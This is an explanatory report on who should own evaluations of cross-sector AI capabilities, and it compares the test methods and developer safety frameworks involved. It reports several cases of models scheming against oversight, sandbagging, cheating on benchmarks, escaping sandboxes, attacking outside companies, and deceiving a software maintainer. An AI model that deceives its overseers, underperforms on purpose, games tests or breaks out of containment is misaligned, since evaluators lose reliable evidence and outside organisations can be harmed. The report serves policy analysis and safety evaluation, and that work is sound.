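# Who should evaluate AI capabilities that cut across sectors

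## Why no sector regulator is responsible for these capabilities

A single general-purpose AI model can draft letters, write computer code and answer medical questions, and companies build products for particular industries on top of it. Some abilities that such models have, or may soon have, create risk in every industry that uses them. A model might deceive the people who oversee it, copy itself to other computers, recognise when someone is testing it, or help people carry out cyberattacks. Researchers look for these abilities with structured tests called capability evaluations. Governments have not settled who should run the tests, because most divide the oversight of technology among sector regulators, each with legal power over one industry or use, such as medicines, aviation or banking.

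### Testing an ability and approving a use

A regulator that approves a product normally knows what the product is for. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares AI with drugs and engines. Testers of those products can be fairly confident about how buyers will use them and under what conditions, so they can weigh benefit against harm, and the regulator rejects a new cancer drug that does not work.

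A general-purpose model has no stated purpose specific to one sector, and its own developer may not know everything it can do. The UK Government acknowledged this in *A pro innovation approach to AI regulation government response* (February 2024). This is partly why capability evaluations exist. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition of them that covers a system's unplanned and emerging abilities as well as its planned ones. Evaluators usually test the model itself (such as GPT-4) rather than the products that companies build from it (such as ChatGPT).

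*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a severe loss of human control over an AI system. The system must have the necessary abilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A model might have the ability to break into a computer network but no propensity to do so, and it might run on a machine with no internet connection. Sector regulators are well placed to judge the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (the report's examples include energy grids and financial systems), what the AI can reach, and what its users permit it to do. A regulator can find all of that out by inspecting a bank or a power company, but the model already has its abilities before any such company buys it.

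### The four main examples

Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI system's own aims and actions. Two forms of it interfere directly with testing. A model may behave better when evaluators examine its inclinations, or it may deliberately do badly when they examine its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of such abilities on how well each test measured what it set out to measure. They rate strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not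 a probability. It has the broadest evidence of the eight properties they examined, but they could not tell whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself without human help. Uuk and colleagues divide it into exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it copes with the new surroundings. A copy on an outside server is much harder for the developer to control. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and it copied them to new servers. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Uuk and colleagues found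 only two usable studies, with conflicting results, and they call the evidence "speculative". Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is a weak guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

Situational awareness is a model's ability to access and use information about itself, how others can modify it, and its circumstances. It includes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its working notes that the odd tasks might be a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, but Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness "weakly implausible", because the best-designed study they reviewed found evidence against it and the favourable ones could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the breadth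 of the term. A model can recognise a test without knowing much about its own workings, and that recognition is enough to spoil the result. Deception also depends on this awareness, since a model has to notice an evaluation before it can deliberately underperform on it.

Cyber-offence uplift is how much better people can break into computer systems with a model's help than without it. The relevant abilities include finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. The danger starts with a person who means harm, whereas a deceptive or self-copying model could cause harm without such a person. More of the evidence also comes from outside laboratories. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools in their operations.

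### One model in a bank, a hospital and a power company

Suppose a developer sells three customers access to the same model. A bank uses it to help decide on loans, a hospital uses it to summarise patient records, and a power company uses it to plan repairs. Suppose also that the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves more carefully during tests.

The bank's supervisor starts from the bank's decisions. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk are technology-agnostic and focus on outcomes. A supervisor applying them would want to know whether the bank understands and controls the errors in its lending. A health regulator would want evidence that the summaries are good enough for the wards that rely on them. Similarly, according to *Towards More Standardized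 AI Evaluation* (2026), US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI that companies use to support their regulatory claims ties the credibility of the evidence to the "context of use". The power company's auditors would look at network security. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including cybersecurity audits of American bulk power systems.

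All three regulators could do their work properly and approve what they saw. None would have a reason to check whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested, although that behavior may have distorted the evidence all three reviewed. If they did all decide to check, each would run the same difficult test on the same model, using staff hired for their expertise in other subjects.

In 2024 the UK Government preferred to regulate most AI by use, since the risk depends on where and how people use a system, but it made an exception for highly capable general-purpose models. It reasoned that a single flaw in one of these models could cause harm across the whole economy, that the models did not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator", and that existing rules mostly bound the organisations deploying AI, which might be unable to find the flaw. Britain has not closed this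 gap since. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) included a call for a single AI regulator. Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models.

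Other countries' rules follow a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 43 provisions that fall on deployers and 40 that fall on providers. It also finds that the duty to evaluate generally depends on the application, and seldom on the capability of the underlying model. The European Union is the notable exception, with separate classifications for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models.

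Sector rules also cover the sectors unevenly. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sorted 684 American federal documents on AI by industry and compared them with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each industry is. Finance and healthcare received less attention than their ratings suggest, while national security and public administration received a good deal. The count includes proposals that never became law and omits general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, so it does not prove that banks and hospitals lack protection. But the uneven coverage makes it harder to assume that some sector's rules will happen to cover a general capability.

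A serious objection to all this is that harm occurs only in use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that evaluators who study a model in isolation cannot identify concrete harms, because those depend on the users, the organisation and the task. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise holds that tests of GPT-4 reveal very little about the safety of an app built on it, and adds that small later changes can override a model's safety features. This seems a good reason not to treat a capability test as a safety certificate, and the British government disclaimed any such certificate when it set up its testing institute. It is a much weaker reason to leave the tests out, because no trial of a record-summarising tool on a hospital ward would reveal that the model could copy itself to a rented server. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining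 Frontier*, describes the arrangement that follows from both points, in which legislators add rules for frontier models (those at or near the best performance of their time) on top of sector rules, and sector regulators keep to the areas they know best.

Cyber-offence is a partial exception. Security agencies have long been responsible for protecting a state's networks, so they already have a reason to take an interest when models get better at hacking. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities, and asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while capability assessments took place.

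A security agency's responsibility does not extend far beyond hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes covert cooperation among the agents beforehand. The break-in is plainly a security agency's business, but no existing agency is obviously responsible for evaluating whether a developer's agents will conceal their plans from the developer.

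### What it means to own an evaluation

An evaluation involves several jobs, so the question of who should do it has several parts. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence by those methods, and judging the evidence and writing the report. For a simple test of a model, the first stage means choosing or building a set of questions and tasks, which takes experts in the relevant danger as well as in AI. The second means running the model through them, which often takes a lot of engineering. The third means interpreting the scores and deciding whether more tests or corrective measures are needed.

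Different bodies can handle different stages of an audit. In US regulation of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, every type of auditor helps develop the methods, public bodies and the operators' internal auditors collect the evidence, and only public bodies judge it.

For brevity, Stein and colleagues leave out what happens after the report. With frontier models, acting on the result should count as a fourth job, because the body that tests often has no power to act. When the UK Government set up its institute, it specified that the institute was not a regulator and that, if it found a dangerous capability, it would talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the existing authorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a system in which drug companies set their own standards and nobody can refuse approval. The owner of an evaluation is therefore the institution accountable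 for choosing the test, gathering the evidence, judging it and passing the result to whoever can act on it, though it may hire others for parts of the work.

The quality of the evidence depends heavily on how much of the model the evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

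| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning or with its safety filters off | A first view of dangerous abilities, though the results depend on which prompts the evaluator happens to try |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and train it further on chosen data | More accurate estimates and a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do |
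| White-box | See and alter all the internal states, and train the model towards any goal | A chance to find abilities that inputs and outputs alone never reveal |

Outsiders with deeper access also have more they could leak, including trade secrets and ways around the safeguards. Evaluators need information and time as well. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025.

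Six kinds of institution could own these evaluations, or share the jobs:

- Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their own models, with full access to them.
- Government AI institutes are state technical bodies that test advanced models, usually without power to regulate. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), and UK AISI describes its evaluations as measuring capabilities that may pose risks. The American one, in the Commerce Department, is CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has had "Super Intelligence" in its name and the initials CAISSI.
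- National-security agencies, such as the US National Security Agency, deal with cyberattacks and other threats to the state.
- Sector regulators oversee the banks, hospitals and power companies that put models to use.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- Independent evaluators, such as the research groups METR and Apollo Research, test models from outside, generally by agreement with the developer.

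## What each evaluation requires

In most tests for the four abilities, the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run programs without (in theory) affecting anything outside. The evaluator has to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, so that the test does not understate it. This can involve better prompts, more tools, extra training or removed safeguards. The evaluations otherwise differ a good deal. For example, software can score most cyber tests, but someone usually has to read the transcript to tell a deception from a mistake.

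### Deception

Apollo Research published the best-known tests for scheming, which means pursuing unintended goals while hiding the fact, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* in December 2024. The evaluator gives the model a goal, some ordinary office work, and a set of files that includes a document showing that its developers intend to stop or replace it. The sandbox also gives the model a way to act on this information, such as a settings file that controls the monitoring. If the model changes the file, the evaluator asks what it did. A covert act followed by a false denial is the clearest evidence of scheming. Once OpenAI's o1 model had schemed, it remained deceptive in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

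Testing for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, needs a different design because a low score might only mean low ability. Apollo set the same kind of arithmetic questions under two conditions with different documentation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documentation included a reason to do well, and 34% when it included a warning that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills. A gap that large is hard to explain except as sandbagging, although the warning was unusually clear.

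Clear hints make a scenario look like a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 against covert behaviour, and its rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models also behaved better when their reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, and evaluators cannot tell how much from the score alone.

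In July 2026, a UK AISI cyber exercise with live internet access accidentally produced evidence from outside such staged scenarios. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, that invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The incident partly answers the objection that models deceive only when artificial prompts push them to.

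However, it is poor evidence about how often models deceive. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some later agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. UK AISI also cannot yet say to what extent the main agent believed the episode was fictional.

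The model's written reasoning can help with that kind of doubt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking the outside company was arguably unauthorised. An evaluator who saw only the agents' actions could have attributed them to confusion about the limits of the task. Questioning a model afterwards is less dependable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models that had cheated on tests often failed to admit it, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

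### Replication

Letting a model try to copy itself across the internet would be irresponsible, so evaluators split the process into stages and test those. UK AISI established this approach in April 2025 with RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. For many of the steps that would interact with the real world, the evaluator builds a substitute, such as a mock cloud provider.

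In its headline figures, RepliBench counts a family of tasks as passed if the model has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models that UK AISI tested, passed 15 of the 20 families, but only nine when just the hardest version of each was counted. It could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights past simple security, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate of the best models on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% for models in 2023.

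These figures do not convert easily into a probability that a model could replicate. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But a real agent could retry a failed stage, and a single success among thousands of agents might be enough. The stand-ins also add error, since a mock identity check may be easier or harder to fool than a bank's.

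The summer's incidents provide some unplanned evidence on the separate stages. In one, Mythos 5 tried to get an account on a public software registry, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the model tried several ways to get money for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that did not require one. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out.

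One run is weak evidence, but it fits what Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026, that identity checks still obstruct models. Computer security looks like a weaker obstacle than it did in RepliBench, at least for the strongest models. An up-to-date suite would need harder security tasks than the 2025 one, and probably a full rehearsal on an isolated network.

### Situational and evaluation awareness

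The simplest measure of situational awareness is a quiz. The *Situational Awareness Dataset* (Laine and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 13,000 questions about things like what kind of system the model is and whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Uuk and colleagues found that a model can answer many such questions from memorised text. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) therefore used 11 tasks that require the model to reason about itself and its surroundings. None of the models that DeepMind tested, up to May 2025, showed a worrying level of situational awareness.

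To test for evaluation awareness, the evaluator mixes transcripts of tests with transcripts of genuine use and asks the model to tell them apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts and prompts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it would correctly rank a test and a genuine exchange 83% of the time, where guessing would score 0.5. The human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work, which matter most for dangerous abilities. Models have improved greatly since this study.

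That experiment depends on records of genuine use, which developers have in quantity and outsiders mostly lack. It also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model may do so more or less often when nobody asks. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about testing, though a model might recognise a test without writing it down. With white-box access, they can also suppress internal patterns associated with recognising a test, which comes closest to showing how recognition affects the result. When Anthropic did this in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved worse in some cases.

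A model's ability to recognise tests can badly distort the other evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 2% of them, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. It helps to make the tests more realistic, and to estimate how often the model recognises them and report that rate alongside the score.

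The summer of 2026 also produced the opposite error, in which models took real companies for part of a test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact reachable, and three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of the relevant runs that it had reached a real system, and went on attacking in all four.
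- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation. Among its grounds was the date on the systems, 2026, which it took as proof of staging.
- An unreleased research model concluded late in its run that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic notes that the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do suggest that a measure of evaluation awareness should count both tests mistaken for real use and real use mistaken for tests, because a model that calls everything a test would recognise every evaluation but be dangerous in real use.

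### Cyber-offence

Cyber tests usually start with capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on a machine with a security flaw, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Software checks the answer, which makes thousands of runs practical. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and has since added benchmarks that require a model to find previously unknown flaws.

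A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, on which an attacker has to chain steps together. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers at UK AISI tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They counted the steps completed as well as full successes, to give models credit for partial progress. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22. Two months later, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

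The token budget affects results nearly as much as the model does. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator who can afford only the smaller budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do, and two institutions can get different results from the same model without either making a mistake. Most ranges lack the human defenders that a real network may have, which raises the estimate.

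An agent can capture a flag without exploiting the flaw the test was built around. The benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack was ExploitGym, whose paper appeared on 11 May 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. By July some of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet and read the paper and its code, and most had worked out the correct flag by cheating. The published grading rules require an agent to use the intended flaw as well as capture the flag, but OpenAI's version did not check for this, so it would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, lists how publishing benchmarks affects later tests among its open questions.

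Failures can also mislead evaluators, because the task may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, which suggests that impossible tasks encourage cheating as well as lowering the score. UK AISI likewise found that faulty prompts in some of its runs had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no legitimate solution. It is now adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

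It may also be unclear how far a result generalises. UK AISI's 122 runs in July covered two ranges, so they provide much evidence about those ranges and less about networks in general. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results, which would at least require them to state whether their claims apply only to what they tested or more broadly.

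### Uplift trials

A range shows what a model can do alone. An uplift trial shows how much the model helps people, which is closer to the question a security agency would ask about criminals. NIST published a draft guide to evaluating uplift on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives its number as SP 2400-801 and invites comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

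The usual method is a randomised controlled trial. The evaluator recruits people with a chosen level of skill and assigns them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task and amount of time, but only one can use the model. Graders then score the work without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

Suppose that 60 people attempt a task without the model and 15 succeed, while 27 of another 60 succeed with it. The rates are 25% and 45%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move that figure, is the square root of (0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 60) + (0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60), or about 8.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 37 points. The model probably helps, but the effect could be slight or could more than double the success rate.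 If a developer had promised extra safeguards above an uplift of 10 points, this result would not show whether the developer had to apply them.

The interval's width shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing it takes a much larger trial. If the success rates stayed the same, an interval of 10 to 30 points would take about 336 people instead of 120, and one of 15 to 25 points would take about 1,340. At two days' work each, the largest trial would take about 2,700 days of participants' time, plus time for graders and supervisors. Evaluators may run out of suitable people before they run out of money, especially if the trial needs trained security specialists.

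A model's effect is even harder to measure when successes are rare. If one person in 60 succeeded without the model and four in 60 with it, the success rate would have quadrupled, but the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 12 percentage points, which includes no effect. This is a problem because hardly anyone succeeds at the most dangerous tasks. Evaluators can score partial progress instead, as UK AISI does on its ranges, but then they have to show that partial progress predicts success.

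Sample size is only one of the problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies a social science framework of four kinds of validity and adds a principle of transparency and repeatability. The arithmetic above concerns statistical validity. The trial also has to show that the model caused the difference (internal validity), which it can't do if people in the control group use a chatbot at home. The task has to represent the harm that worries the evaluator (construct validity), and the result has to hold for people other than the recruits (external validity), who may be students when the worry is about professional criminals.

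Some of this is harder for AI than for medicine. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about such trials. The difficulties it describes include models that change quickly, users whose skill with AI varies, and baselines that shift. The baseline seems the hardest to fix. A control group with only a search engine made sense in 2023, but by late 2026 an attacker without the newest model would use an older or freely downloadable one, and uplift measured against that would be smaller. Either baseline can be legitimate, but the resulting uplift figures are not comparable with each other. The practitioners' remedies include shared libraries of standard tasks, as well as test systems that record exactly which model version people used.

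### When the tests reached real companies

Four sets of cyber tests in 2026 ended with models acting against outside systems.

| Test | Internet access the tester intended | How the models got out | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | None, apart from a channel for installing software | They broke through the restrictions | A security alert on 19 July, after weeks of activity |
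| Anthropic's tests with Irregular, a security company | None | A configuration error had left the internet open | A review of 141,006 past runs, begun on 23 July |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | None | A configuration error, as above | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| UK AISI's range | Open, so that agents could download tools | They used the access they had | A security alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began |

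The damage varied. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations, and in the most serious case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. At Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

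Evaluators switched off the models' cyber safeguards in all of these tests, a practice that is hard to give up because they want to measure underlying ability. A model under evaluation can therefore be more dangerous than the version the public later uses. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that requires containment only for pre-release tests would not have covered it.

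The variety of settings in the table suggests that no single precaution is enough. Switching off internet access did not contain OpenAI's agents, which found previously unknown flaws in the software that enforced the restriction. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not contain it either, and in Anthropic's case this made matters worse because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. An evaluator needs technical barriers that hold even if the model tries to get past them, and must check them before each test.

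Monitoring evaluations while they run seems to be the most urgent improvement. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and using forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. UK AISI contained its problem within about an hour of discovering it, so almost all of the delay came before the discovery. Its alert came from general security monitoring, and it is now building a system to watch evaluations live and block actions outside their scope.

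Tighter containment can make an evaluation less accurate, because real attackers use the internet and an agent without it may look weaker than it is. UK AISI allows some internet access under detailed controls and requires a justification each time. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. An evaluation's owner still has to settle these points when it hires a contractor, because the two sides can misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and Irregular did about whether the internet was on.

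An institution that wants to run cyber tests on frontier models now has to plan for legal liability as well as security. *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California nevertheless sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including that attack.

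### Requirements compared

The entries in the table below are judgements based on the methods and incidents above. They describe what a serious evaluation of a frontier model needs, and a rough first look would need less. "Secret threat knowledge" means information about real attackers or weaknesses that a government or company would not publish. For example, American national-security agencies keep their own cyber benchmark classified.

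| Evaluation | Access to the model | Secret threat knowledge | Specialist staff | Computing | Secure facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Written reasoning; internals to check for test recognition | Little or none | Researchers who design scenarios and read transcripts | Moderate, for many repeated runs | A sandbox with imitation tools |
| Replication | Safeguards off; extra training helps | Some, on how providers detect fraud and intrusion | Cloud and security engineers | Moderate, but high for a full rehearsal | An isolated network with mock banks and cloud services |
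| Situational and evaluation awareness | Internals, plus records of genuine use | None | Researchers who study models' internals | Low for quizzes, higher for work on internals | Protection for model weights and users' data |
| Cyber, single tasks | Safeguards off | Useful for writing unpublished tasks | Security researchers | Moderate | A sandbox with verified isolation |
| Cyber, simulated networks | Safeguards off, with a large token budget | High if the range imitates particular attackers or critical systems | Experienced attackers and network engineers | High | A sealed network with live monitoring and a way to stop runs |
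| Uplift trial | A fixed version, with safeguards off | High if the task follows a real plan of attack | Statisticians, subject experts and independent graders | Low | Supervised rooms and vetted participants |

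## Developers testing their own models

Developers run tests like these on their own models, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. METR proposed such rules in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first set that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a set. The rules at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind govern the strongest models sold to the public.

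### From threshold to release decision

Each policy starts with thresholds, levels of ability at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. Staff test a model and judge whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, or if they can't rule it out, they describe the safeguards and argue that these are good enough. Senior people then decide whether to release the model, use it only inside the company or hold it back.

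Anthropic has published the most detail about how it tests its own models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, usually hear of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

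In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming in advance the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change is reasonable given how quickly benchmarks go out of date, but it leaves more to the judgement of the company's own employees.

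OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025, and the company said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day.

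Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) likewise identifies ability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, before Google deploys a model broadly, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but finds its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

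None of the three frameworks has a threshold for each of the four capabilities.

| Capability | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Part of the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Two research categories (sandbagging and undermining safeguards), no threshold | Part of the misalignment domain |
| Replication | No threshold; the 2023 policy had one | A research category, no threshold | No separate level; the 2024 version had one |
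| Situational and evaluation awareness | No threshold; treated as a possible flaw in the evidence | No category | Earlier versions considered situational awareness together with stealth |
| Cyber-offence | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds | Has its own capability levels |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists research categories, which are areas the company studies without yet committing to particular safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google's AI safety framework added harmful manipulation, which iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes as the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour. This is different from a model deceiving its overseers.

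The frameworks now give less weight to replication, while models have got better at it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that could replicate and adapt would have triggered higher safety standards. In 2024 the company reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered called for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy has no replication threshold. Dropping it may be right, since a model that can copy itself is dangerous mainly if it would also try to escape, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

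Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is odder, because the company tests heavily for cyber-offence and the US government told it to restrict two of its models over this ability. Anthropic says its scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with others elsewhere, for example in its Usage Policy. A reader of the scaling policy therefore can't tell what cyber result would stop a release.

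Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for another ability that matters in every sector, automating AI research. The best evidence about how reliable self-assessment is comes from Anthropic's attempt to apply its threshold.

### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

Developers don't have to negotiate for white-box access to their models or for records of genuine use. They also see models before anyone else does, including research prototypes that never go on sale, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's policy covers some models that the company uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic finds that such a model poses significantly more risk than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

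Developers' skill is a weaker reason than their access for having them test their own models. They don't always draw out a model's full abilities, though the people who trained it should be best at doing so. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The revised policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

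The strongest argument for developers testing their own models is that they can act on the results the same day, by retraining a model, filtering its answers, restricting who uses it or declining to release it.

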